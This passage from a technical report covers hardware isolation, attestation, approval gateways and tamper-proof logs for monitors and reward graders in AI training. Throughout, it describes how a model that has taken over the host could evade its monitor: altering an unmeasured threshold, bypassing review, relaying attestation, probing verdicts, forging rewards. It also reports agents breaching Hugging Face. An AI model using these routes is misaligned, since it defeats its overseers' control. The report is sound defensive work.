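| Intel TDX and current SGX, logical integrity | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | Yes / No | No |
| Intel TDX and current SGX, cryptographic integrity | Yes / Partial | Yes / Partial | Yes / No | No |
| First SGX processors | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | No |
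| Arm CCA | Yes / Partial | Yes / Depends on the chip | Yes / Depends on the chip | No |
| TrustZone | Yes / Depends on the chip | Yes / Depends on the chip | Yes / Depends on the chip | Not by default |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Only against the customer's own machine | Only against the customer's own machine | Only against the customer's own machine | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption works against someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after pulling out a module, but is weaker against someone who keeps watching it. Intel's method encrypts memory in 16-byte pieces, and the same data at the same address under the same key always has the same encrypted form. If the monitor always stores its verdict in one place, "allow" and "block" each have a recognisable encrypted form, and someone who keeps watching can follow the verdicts without the key. Intel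 suggests that programs mix fresh random values into such data at every write, which takes extra memory.

### What no isolated environment guarantees

The hardware does not protect the monitor from bugs in its own code. If the model takes over the monitor through a bug in its parser, the isolation also prevents the company's administrators from inspecting the VM's memory from the host to find out what happened. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly assume in their design that hostile inputs are handled correctly. The company can rely on that assumption more safely if it keeps the parser small and sends the monitor's log to another machine as the monitor writes it.

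The hardware cannot verify that the monitor's inputs are true. Arm's specification defines integrity to mean that the value a Realm reads from a protected location changes only if the Realm wrote to that location or agreed to the change. This covers the threshold, but not the next command, which arrives through shared memory, or the log that the sandbox's kernel writes.

The host also decides when the monitor runs. Mordaunt says that on Arm's architecture the host still controls availability, and the same is true of SEV-SNP and TDX. Failing closed limits the harm only if every command waits for approval. If the company instead let commands run immediately and had the monitor review them afterwards, the host could pause the monitor for an hour, and the model could work unreviewed during that time. The host can also discard the monitor's alarms before they reach the network. Encrypting the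 alarms prevents forgery but not deletion, so a machine elsewhere should expect regular messages from the monitor and treat a missing one as an alarm.

Timing can reveal secrets as well. Intel's specification describes how a hypervisor can set a timer to interrupt a confidential VM after every instruction and observe the machine each time. The TDX module is designed to detect this and make it harder. A hypervisor can also cause page faults to learn which part of a program is running, or watch which parts of the cache the program uses. Singh lists both methods among the attacks that SEV-SNP does not cover. The usual remedy is to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This is difficult when the monitor is a language model, because it looks up an entry in a large table for each piece of text it reads. The monitored model already has the commands it wrote, but the pattern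 of lookups could help it reconstruct the monitor's confidential instructions.

The model may be able to learn the monitor's threshold without measuring anything inside the processor, by submitting slightly different commands from its sandbox and noting which ones the monitor blocks. Isolation can't hide these verdicts, because they have to leave the TEE to be of any use. The company would have to limit how often the model may try again after a refusal, or treat a run of commands that score close to the threshold as suspicious.

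## Checking that the intended monitor is running

A confidential VM protects whatever code starts in it, including the wrong code. If the model has taken over the host, it can choose which disk image the hypervisor loads, so it could start an altered monitor that approves every command, and the isolation would hide the change. The company therefore needs evidence from the chip of what started, and must check it on a machine the model does not control. Suppose the company keeps a small key server in another room for this purpose.

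### From source code to released keys

1. The company builds the monitor reproducibly, so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Otherwise an outside inspector could read the source code but could not tell whether the server runs it.
2. The company computes the expected hash, which is the measurement the chip should record for this file, and stores it on the key server.
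3. The chip measures the launch. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the security processor adds the content of each starting page, and data about the page, to a running hash called the launch digest, as Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) explain in *EXIA*. The hypervisor supplies these pages unencrypted, so they must not contain secrets.
4. The key server sends the VM a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. An attacker cannot reply with a report saved yesterday, because that report lacks today's number.
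5. The VM generates a pair of keys and asks the chip for a signed report. The report contains the launch digest, the firmware version and a field that the VM fills in itself, here with the nonce and its new public key. The chip signs this field without interpreting it.
6. The key server follows the certificate chain. It checks that the chip's key signed the report and that the manufacturer certified the chip's key. Without the chain, as Gloria Z points out, the company would know only that some key had signed the hash.
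7. The key server checks the firmware version and rejects any version with known security flaws.
8. If every check succeeds, the key server encrypts the monitor's secrets with the VM's public key and sends them. They include the key that decrypts the monitor's model weights and the key with which the monitor signs its approvals.

An altered monitor's hash does not match the expected one, so the monitor never receives the signing key and cannot issue a valid approval. If the surrounding system blocks every action that lacks a valid approval, the model can stop the monitor but cannot replace it with one that can issue valid approvals.

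The procedure assumes that nobody can forge the report, but an attacker with a stolen signing key could. Researchers who manipulated the motherboard's firmware could also forge it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A monitor that uses a graphics processor also needs a separate report from that processor.

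### A measured monitor with an unmeasured threshold

Even a genuine report covers only what the chip hashed. Suppose the monitor gives each command a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks the command if the score reaches a threshold. At startup, the monitor reads the threshold, normally 0.5, from a settings file on the server's disk. The launch digest covers the operating system and the monitor's program, but not this file.

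The model, now in control of the host, changes the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 1.01 and restarts the VM. The monitor's program is still exactly the one the company built, so the digest matches, the signature is valid, and the key server releases the secrets. The model then issues a command that searches the server for the answer key. The command scores 0.97, which is below 1.01, so the monitor approves it. Because the highest possible score is 1, the monitor signs an approval for every command it receives.

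The company could make the program reject thresholds above 1, but the model could choose 0.99 and silence nearly every alarm. A better fix is to include the threshold in the measured image. Changing the threshold would then change the image's hash, so the company would need a new expected hash each time it adjusted the monitor. The hypervisor could also read the threshold, because it can read the starting image. *SinClave* (2023) raises the same objection to an earlier design that measured a program's whole configuration.

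*SinClave* also describes an alternative, in which the measured image contains the owner's cryptographic identity and the program starts only with a configuration that the owner has approved. The company could then change the threshold by signing a new file. But the model could restore an old signed file with a threshold of 0.9, because a signature does not show whether a file is the latest version. If the company has its own key server, the simplest solution is to send the current threshold with the other secrets in the last step. The monitor would have to refuse to start without that threshold.

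Unmeasured files can control more than a small setting such as a threshold, and in some programs they determine nearly all the behaviour. *SinClave* describes an attacker who starts a genuine, correctly measured program with a different configuration. The program passes attestation and receives the secrets meant for the real application. A monitor built on a language model has the same weakness if its prompt is not measured, because someone could replace the prompt with an instruction to approve everything. The public records for WhatsApp's AI features cover prompts as well as software images, and the security company NCC Group (2025) included both in its audit.

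### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs features such as message summaries in AMD confidential VMs so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, cannot read the messages. The user's phone acts as the key server. Before the phone sends anything, it compares the VM's measurements with a record held by a third party, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

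The security company Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing the system before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 issues, eight of high severity, in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. The company later described the most instructive ones in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

One high-risk gap resembled the unmeasured threshold. The system loaded environment variables after the chip had taken the measurement. These variables are text settings that a program receives when it starts, and some can make it load extra code. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to run their own code inside the TEE and copy every message, and attestation would still have succeeded. Meta left the variables outside the measurement but now checks them strictly and rejects the dangerous ones.

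Another gap was that the measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have described fake devices that needed access to protected memory, and the guest's operating system would have granted it. The TEE would have opened its own memory even though the chip's ownership checks worked correctly. Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

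The auditors also found faults in how the phone checked the report, which contained no nonce or timestamp. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta added a random number from the phone's connection request to each report.

The phone also accepted the firmware version stated in the report, although old, compromised firmware could put a newer version number in it. Meta's app now reads the version from the certificate for the chip's signing key, where AMD records it and the firmware cannot change it.

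Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight unfixed, all low-severity or informational, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to implementation mistakes rather than the TEE model, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Outsiders still cannot fully reproduce the VM images, which weakens the link between the published source code and the expected hash.

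The training company should assume that its own first attempt has similar gaps. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which engineers supply bad inputs and confirm that the system rejects them. The company could set the threshold to 1.01, replay an old report and load outdated firmware, checking after each that the key server withholds the secrets.

### Compromise after launch

The launch digest stays the same once the VM is running. Suppose that an hour after startup, the model submits a command that exploits a bug in the monitor's parser and takes over the monitor. If the key server then requests another report, the chip signs the same digest as before, because it hashed the starting pages only at launch. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, even though the measurement is an hour old.

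In *EXIA*, Huang and colleagues try to extend measurement to what happens later. Their starting point is that the host cannot write directly into protected memory, so an attack of this kind has to begin with data that the program accepts from outside. They hash every such input before the program receives it and add the result to a running measurement, which also depends on the order of the inputs. The user, who knows what they sent, computes the expected value and compares it with the measurement.

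For example, the company might send programs A, B and C to its reward model. If the host replaces B with another program, the returned measurement differs from the one the company computed for A, B and C, and the company discards the scores. The component that keeps this measurement runs inside the TEE at a higher privilege level than the reward model. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the reward model could record harmless inputs in place of the real ones.

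The measured slowdown is small for large jobs. *EXIA* slowed the training of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters by 0.47%. For LeNet-5, a very small image classifier, it increased image processing time by 1.15% to 18.30%, depending on how many images the program handled at once.

The current version works only when the verifier knows every input, so it suits a reward model that scores stored programs better than it suits the monitor. Huang and colleagues argue that their method reduces security problems to reliability problems, because only inputs the user intended can reach the program unnoticed. This holds when the user is honest, but the monitor's inputs come from the model, which is the suspected attacker. If the model puts an exploit in one of its commands, the company's copy of the log contains the same command and the two measurements match. *EXIA* would reveal that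 the host had swapped commands, but not that a genuine command was malicious. It also doesn't cover side channels, physical attacks or denial of service.

Regularly restarting the monitor from its measured image would remove an intruder present only in the monitor's memory. The model could exploit the same bug again after each restart, so restarts only give defenders more time to find the bug.

### Which machine answered

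The key server sends the secrets over a network, and the model may control the host's part of it. Most internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol in which the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS combines this with attestation. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues state in *Separate but Together* that this combination must guarantee that the encrypted channel ends inside the TEE.

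In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) used formal methods, which model protocols mathematically, to examine what an attacker on the network could achieve against two such protocols. These were Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols. In both, the server sends its attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks the server's software but not its identity. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a TEE.

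Proving which software is running doesn't identify the machine, because a reproducible build has the same hash wherever it runs. Suppose an accomplice of the model buys a server with the same kind of chip, starts the company's monitor image on it, and uses a physical attack to read its memory. The model then redirects the key server's connection to that machine. It returns the right hash and nonce, signed by a genuine chip, and the key server sends it the key for signing approvals. Sardar and colleagues write that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world is enough to threaten every connection of this type.

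The company can prevent diversion by listing the chips in its own servers and accepting reports only from those chips. WhatsApp's system originally lacked this restriction, according to heise online's *Writing Help*, and Meta has since limited which chips its app trusts. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a version for customers who do not own the hardware, in which an organisation vouches that a machine belongs to it.

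Checking reports against a list of chips does not stop a relay attack, in which the attacker sits between the key server and the genuine VM, passes on the request for a report, and returns the VM's real report as its own. The right chip has signed the report, but the key server's encrypted channel ends at the attacker. The only thing that might prevent this is the information the VM puts in the report's free field to tie the report to one connection.

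*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tested seven choices for that field with ProVerif, a program that searches protocol models for attacks. The choices were the client's connection nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value computed from the client's opening message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. All seven failed. A nonce alone gives the least protection, because the attacker only has to forward it. Meta used a nonce alone when it fixed the missing freshness after the audit. The nonce stopped attackers from reusing old reports but did not tie a new report to the phone's own connection.

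The company's procedure puts both a nonce and a public key in the field. ProVerif found a relay attack on that combination too, but the attack needs the VM's private key, so its importance depends on how easily such keys leak. *TEE Anchor* argues that, if the software and hardware otherwise work as intended, only a physical attack can extract them. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) answers that a key can also be predictable. It cites a flaw that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but does not claim that the flaw broke any attested TLS product. The model would most likely get the key through a bug in the monitor itself. The company can limit the damage by having the VM create a new key at every start and never write it to disk.

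The IETF now has a working group on the problem, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. An early charter text required the group to bind evidence to the TLS connection, make it fresh for each connection and work with researchers on formal analysis. Sardar (2026) describes the group as the first in the IETF with formal analysis in its charter.

One proposal before the group would move attestation to after the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. By then the two sides share secrets that depend on the whole exchange, and the VM can tie its report to those secrets. A relaying attacker has two separate connections with different secrets, so a report made for one connection does not match the other's secrets. Trail of Bits recommended this approach to developers.

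In 2026 it was still unsettled whether attestation should happen inside the TLS handshake or after it. A competing draft, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026), keeps it inside. Sardar and colleagues object that the draft's evidence includes no shared secret and therefore does not prevent relays. Sardar has a stake in the dispute because he co-authored the post-handshake proposal, and the formal analysis of that proposal was not finished. But the IETF draft that he had analysed was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026, and the vendor Privasys moved its software to post-handshake attestation in September.

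A company that cannot wait for a standard could add a check to its existing connections. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which holds back the client's sensitive data until it has verified that the server's key for that connection came from inside the TEE. The connection then continues as ordinary TLS.

### Attestation for customers and regulators

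Besides letting a company check its own monitor, attestation can give outsiders evidence that a monitor ran, even if they have no access to the server. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system for developers who offer an AI agent online and want to keep its design private. The developer puts a guardrail, a monitor that checks the agent's inputs and outputs, in a public program. The TEE measures this program, which then loads the private agent. With each response, the user can get a signed report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the request and response. The user recomputes both to confirm that the response came through this version of the guardrail.

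The system's developers altered the guardrail's code, the signed report and the response to test verification. It detected all 10 changes to the code, all 100 to the report and all 100 to the response. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they did not include attacks on the TEE.

On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the guardrails and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Each report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took the user about 0.005 seconds. The machine running the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one. The multiple is this high mostly because the ordinary machine was very small, while an enclave needs enough memory to hold all its software. A company that already runs large training servers would not face the same increase.

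The paper warns that its proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In its tests, the Llama Guard 3 guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing against it until harmful responses get through. The agent is another risk because the TEE does not measure it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so the paper suggests loading the agent only as text prompts. The paper's guardrails also called language models on outside services. The report shows that the program made those calls, but the user still has to trust the services.

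Verifiably scoped monitoring assures the people being monitored that the monitor stays within agreed limits. AI companies search customers' chats for dangerous use, and a customer cannot tell whether the same system also searches for other things, such as political opinions. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the customer and the AI company both sign a Plan that sets out what the monitor may look for. An open-source language model in a TEE carries out the Plan and never evaluates questions outside it. Neither side can change the scope without a new signature from the other. The system is mainly intended for customers whose contracts forbid the AI company from keeping their data, which normally makes this kind of monitoring difficult.

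The attestation shows the customer which Plan and which classifier ran on the chats that reached the TEE. It can't show that the AI company kept no readable copy elsewhere, or that the classifier judged the chats correctly. Dishonest customers can also practise against an open classifier, as dishonest developers can with Proof-of-Guardrail. Proof-of-Guardrail ran its language models on outside services, so its measurements are a poor guide to the overhead of scoped monitoring. Scoped monitoring runs its language model inside the TEE, which needs enough memory and computing power for the whole model.

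## Making the monitor see every action and its verdict count

Suppose the company has followed every step so far. The monitor runs in a confidential VM, the key server has checked its measurement, and the monitor holds the key for signing approvals. The model controls the host and tries to upload the company's source code to a server on the internet. Because the host carries commands from the sandbox to the monitor, the model can pass on the harmless ones and run the upload without submitting it for review. It can also submit the upload and run it even if the monitor returns "block", because the program that acts on the verdict is on the host too. Attestation succeeds in both cases, since nobody has altered the monitor.

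The company therefore also needs every action to go through the monitor before it takes effect. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it was Anderson's second demand. And the company needs whatever carries out the actions to refuse any that the monitor hasn't approved.

Monitoring can miss actions even when nobody attacks the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had until then concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of its frontier models. The monitoring did not cover every job in which a model used tools, and OpenAI has since extended it.

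### Where to put the monitor

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor inside the agent's own software, the easiest place to put one. When the agent calls a tool, for example to send an email, the monitor checks the call against a set of rules and releases it only if they allow it. The rules can be precise because the monitor has access to the tool's name and arguments. But Hempel and colleagues object that such monitors cover only the tools the agent declares and miss any script it writes and runs. This limitation matters on the training server, where the model's whole job is to write and run programs.

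Their own monitor, Kairos, avoids this gap. It runs on the host and controls the virtual machine's three channels to the outside: the files in the working directory, the network and the user's terminal. Tool calls and scripts both reach it as the same kind of operation.

Kairos can also postpone a decision. Suppose a web page tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. This could be ordinary setup or the start of an attack. Kairos writes the script to a copy of the directory that only the agent sees and lets the agent continue. If the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the request and can discard the script. Kairos holds a network request that would change something elsewhere at the boundary and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, it must wait for the decision. When the language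 model that judges doubtful cases crashes or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos treats that as a refusal.

Intercepting an operation takes about 1.9 milliseconds for a file and 1.2 for a network request. Holding actions back is more disruptive, because later steps may depend on them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% without a defence. Because Kairos runs on the host, a model that had taken over the training server could switch it off.

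The company could protect the monitor from the host by moving it into the agent's confidential VM, but Abdollahi and colleagues point out that an agent that takes over the VM's kernel would then control the monitor too.

Nested designs add a boundary inside the confidential VM. AMD's SEV-SNP offers several privilege levels within one VM, and the reverse map table records what each level may do with each page. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use these levels in their system, Omega. A small program at the most privileged level sets the permissions for the others. The next level contains the policy checks. The agents run at the lowest level, without a network connection or disk of their own, so they have to request every outside call from the level above. Agents that share one confidential VM need less than a tenth of the memory they would need in separate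 ones.

The prototype that Bodea and colleagues measured did not yet use the privilege levels. They timed a single switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the switches would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. Omega's speed is therefore plausible, but the measurements do not test its internal boundary. The code that checks the agents is also much larger than Anderson's panel would have considered small enough to analyse, because it includes Linux and a Python program.

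Intel's equivalent, TD partitioning, runs nested virtual machines under a trusted layer inside one TDX guest. Hecate, an earlier system for AMD's chips, ran a complete, unmodified guest under such a layer, which included a network firewall.

The table compares these placements. "Works" means that the monitor stays intact and still sees every outside action.

| Where the monitor runs | The agent controls its own kernel | An attacker controls the host |
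|---|---|---|
| In the agent's software or ordinary VM | Fails | Fails |
| On the host, as in Kairos | Works | Fails |
| In the agent's confidential VM, at the same level | Fails | Works until the host stops it |
| In the agent's confidential VM, at a higher level, as in Omega | Works | Works until the host stops it |
| In a separate confidential VM, with the host carrying the traffic | Works | Misses whatever the host withholds |
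| In a separate confidential VM that carries the traffic itself, as in Airlock | Works | Works until the host stops it |

### How Airlock connects two confidential VMs

In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues call the agent's confidential VM the workload VM and the supervisor's the Airlock VM. Both run on Arm's CCA. A VM normally gets its disk and network from the host, which exchanges data with it through shared memory and notifies it with interrupts. Airlock replaces the host in both roles.

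The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that keeps Arm's confidential VMs apart, sets up the connection:

1. Each VM gives the RMM a policy that names the other VM by its initial measurement.
2. The RMM checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements match the VMs that are running.
3. It maps one region of memory, 32 megabytes in the prototype, into these two VMs and nowhere else.
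4. It removes any memory that the workload VM shares with the host and prevents it from sharing more.
5. It adds the policy to the Airlock VM's attestation and accepts no later changes.

The company's key server can therefore use the attestation to check the supervisor's code, identify the workload VM the supervisor is connected to, and confirm that this VM shares memory with nothing else.

The two VMs still need a way to signal each other when a message is waiting. Abdollahi and colleagues added a command to the RMM that delivers an interrupt from one VM directly to the other. The RMM reserves a slot for these interrupts in the processor's interrupt hardware, clears it whenever the host takes over, and rejects any attempt by the host to forge one. A signal and its reply take 9.9 microseconds this way, compared with 38.5 when the host passes them on.

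The workload VM has only two working devices, a socket for communication and a file system, and the Airlock VM serves both. If the model takes over the workload VM's kernel and tries the upload again, it can skip the process that normally traps its network calls, but it can still only write a request into the shared memory. The supervisor checks the destination against the list of permitted ones and refuses the request. It opens connections to permitted destinations through the Airlock VM's network card.

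The real passwords and access keys stay in the Airlock VM, and the supervisor adds them only to requests to approved destinations. A website that repeats part of the request in its reply could still reveal a real key to the agent.

Similarly, the workload VM's entire file system sits behind the Airlock VM, which checks every request that reaches it. However, the workload's kernel caches recent files and batches writes, so the supervisor does not see every read and write. That kernel also fills in which user made each request, so a model in control of it could presumably present its own request as coming from the workload VM's administrator, who may have wider rights. The company should therefore apply its most important file rules to every user in that VM.

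This arrangement would fix a weakness in the company's original monitor, which relied on the sandbox kernel's log of files and connections. The Airlock VM instead makes its own record as it serves the requests, though that record still doesn't include work the model does purely in the workload VM's memory.

### What Airlock trusts and leaves out

The guarantees depend on the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock VM. The new signalling code adds only 629 lines to the RMM. The Airlock VM is much larger, because it contains a Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy checks, the software behind both devices and the logging service. Several of these parts read input that the attacker may control.

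Abdollahi and colleagues do not cover physical attacks, denial of service, or the purpose for which an agent takes a permitted action. For example, if the policy lets the agent use a code-sharing site, the agent can publish the source code there.

The workload VM also still reads its devices' settings through the host, and an agent could encode data in those accesses or in their timing. If the model also controls the host, it could use this channel to get data past the supervisor.

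### What the Airlock prototype measured

No processor with CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small board without CCA. Software on the board imitates the separation between worlds, so the timings are estimates. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design, not on attempts to break it.

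They gave an agent 12 tasks, such as searching the web or assembling a picture, and ran each task six times per configuration. The agent called GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. For comparison, they ran the same agent and supervisor together in one confidential VM. These are the mean times per task, before they switched on Airlock's external log:

| Part of the task | One confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
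|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the language model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local system time | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

Airlock made local work a third slower in total and 28% slower per step, but the user notices much less of a slowdown because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. The number of steps the agent took also varied between runs, so small differences in whole-task time mean little. For example, tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but in fewer steps.

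Large transfers slowed the most. The socket between the VMs carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection inside one VM. Its lowest speed was 4.1 gigabits per second, still faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card, so it would not slow internet downloads on this machine. It could slow them on a training server with a much faster card. File operations took at most 14% longer, except when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing. Those writes took 2.5 times as long.

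A company that trains a model would have to measure the slowdown on its own workload. If the language model runs in the same building and answers quickly, the agent waits less and the local slowdown accounts for more of the total.

### A log the attacker cannot rewrite

An agent that takes over the Airlock VM could delete the evidence of how it got there. Airlock therefore sends its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, so removing or reordering records breaks the chain of hashes. Every two seconds, the Airlock VM sends the latest group of records, with a hash that covers all of them, and stores the signed receipt.

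During the delay of a few seconds, an attacker could take over the Airlock VM and destroy records that have not yet left it. Airlock accepts that risk for file accesses. But a new encrypted web connection (HTTPS) must wait until the ledger confirms its record, because nobody can take back data once it has left the machine.

The wait adds 259 milliseconds per connection, mostly for the ledger's reply. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, so the calculated delay is 14.6 × 0.259 = 3.8 seconds. Recording all of a task's file accesses adds only 0.07 seconds. The log raised the measured mean task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds. This increase of 3.6 seconds is slightly below the calculated delay, which is unsurprising given how much the runs varied. Airlock with its log took about 11% longer than the single confidential VM.

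The ledger accepts at most eight kilobytes per entry. When a group of records is larger, the entry holds as many as fit and a count of the rest. An agent could create thousands of files to push the details of one access out of the entry. The group's hash would still reveal a change to the full records on the machine, but if an attacker deleted those records, they could not be recovered from the hash.

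When the agent is idle, the Airlock VM still sends a short record every ten seconds, so a missing record shows that the log has stopped.

### Turning silence into a stop

The host can still deny the Airlock VM processor time, but doing so cuts the agent off from its files and the network, which it can reach only through that VM. The attacker can cause an outage this way but cannot get the upload through.

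A model that controls the host can also start a copy of the agent in an ordinary virtual machine, with a network connection and no supervisor. Airlock does not prevent this, so the company has to set up the machines that the model might try to reach to refuse any request without a fresh approval. For example, it could place a gateway in front of its storage server and its internet connection, on hardware that the training server's administrator cannot control. The gateway would refuse the copied agent's requests because they would arrive without approvals.

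The approval needs more than a signature. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a broker that checks approvals before AI agents change cloud systems. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out similar checks. Each one would block a different trick on the training server:

- The signature must come from the monitor's key, or the host could write its own approvals.
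- The approval must match the exact operation, target and contents. Otherwise the model could get approval for a harmless file and upload the source code.
- It must expire soon, by the gateway's clock. The host could otherwise save an approval and use it after the monitor has stopped.
- It must work only once, so that the model cannot repeat an approved action a thousand times.
- It must follow the current policy, or an approval from before the company tightened its rules would still be valid.

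The gateway only compares two descriptions and looks up a few numbers. It doesn't have to interpret the request, so it can be much simpler than the monitor. This brings it closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

The gateway must also block a disallowed action before it runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes this from letting the action run and then withholding the result. Withholding the result can keep a secret document from the agent, but it cannot reverse an upload.

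If approvals last 30 seconds and the model suspends the monitor at noon, every approval will have expired by 30 seconds past noon. The gateway fails closed, so it then rejects everything, whereas a gateway that failed open would let everything through.

He and Yu built and tested such a broker. They sent it a thousand each of nine kinds of invalid request, including altered, repeated and outdated ones, and it blocked them all. The tests confirm that the checks work, but they assume that the cloud accepts changes only through the broker. The companion paper, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), requires the same condition, so agents may propose actions but hold no lasting credentials. If the model finds an administrator's password for the storage server, it can bypass the gateway.

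The stop can be delayed because the broker keeps its copy of the current revocation number, which cancels older approvals, for five seconds. In the tests, up to 5.2 seconds passed between a cancellation and the first certain refusal. On Amazon's cloud, the broker must also obtain a temporary credential for each action, and Amazon issues these for at least 15 minutes. If an attacker obtained one, its limits would be the main protection until it expired.

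### What failing closed costs

Once every action needs approval, a fault in the monitor stops the company's work just as an attack does. He and Yu call their broker a single point of failure because an outage blocks every agent's changes. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If an action also needs the gateway and the external ledger, each equally reliable and failing independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, and the agents can't act for a little over two hours a month. Spare copies of each service reduce outages, but every copy of the monitor needs the signing key and gives an attacker another target.

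The broker also refuses some legitimate requests. It checks whether the system has changed since the approval. When He and Yu set it to tolerate no change, it rejected 4.2% of requests in their simulation because something had changed in the background. If the broker crashes and cannot determine whether an action went through, it treats the approval as used, and the agent has to apply again. The checks added 28 milliseconds to a typical change on Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud.

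A deliberate stop can be far more expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs that could execute code in its research clusters. It says meeting its stricter security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These drawbacks push engineers to let requests through when the monitor is slow. The company can reduce this pressure by requiring approval only for actions it cannot undo. Airlock takes this approach with its log, and Kairos lets the agent continue on a copy of its files. On the training server, the model could keep editing and testing programs in the sandbox during an outage, while uploads waited. The company would have to discard that work if the monitor later rejected it. It should also record the actions taken during the outage as unevaluated, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* recommends, because counting them as safe would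 make the monitor's record look better than it is.

For emergencies, He and Yu let authorised people sign an override, which the broker checks and logs. The override keys have to stay off the training server. Otherwise a model that controls the server could stop the monitor, wait for an administrator to sign in, and then use the keys to approve its own upload.

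## Protecting reward functions and graders

The training software updates the model's weights using whatever rewards it reads, with no equivalent of a gateway that can refuse an upload the monitor has not approved.

### The path of a reward

Suppose the model writes a program to sort invoices by date, and the program fails a hidden test. The grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward model gives a clarity score between 0 and 1, which the training software multiplies by 0.2 and adds to the grader's result. If the program scores 0.9 for clarity, its reward should be 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An attacker who controls the host can interfere with any of these steps.

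| Step | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|
| The host copies the program from the sandbox to the grader | The program, so that the grader tests a different one |
| The sandbox runs the program on the hidden tests | The answers that go back to the grader |
| The grader compares the answers with the key | The grader's code, the tests or the key |
| The reward model scores clarity | The reward model, its input or its score |
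| The training software combines the scores | Either score, or the factor of 0.2 |
| The training software updates the weights | The reward it uses, or the update itself |

Turning the fail into a pass would raise the reward from 0.18 to 1.18, and could also affect what the model learns from other programs. In many training methods, the model attempts each task several times and the software compares each result with the group's average. Suppose one of four attempts passes, and ignore the clarity scores. The average is 0.25, so the good program is 0.75 above it. If the attacker forges a second pass, the average rises to 0.5 and the good program is only 0.5 above it. Training then reinforces a bad program and reinforces the good one less.

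### Tampering with a score and satisfying a bad one

The model can also earn an undeserved reward without changing anything. If every invoice in the hidden tests comes from the same year, a program that ignores the year will pass. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function. It distinguishes this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

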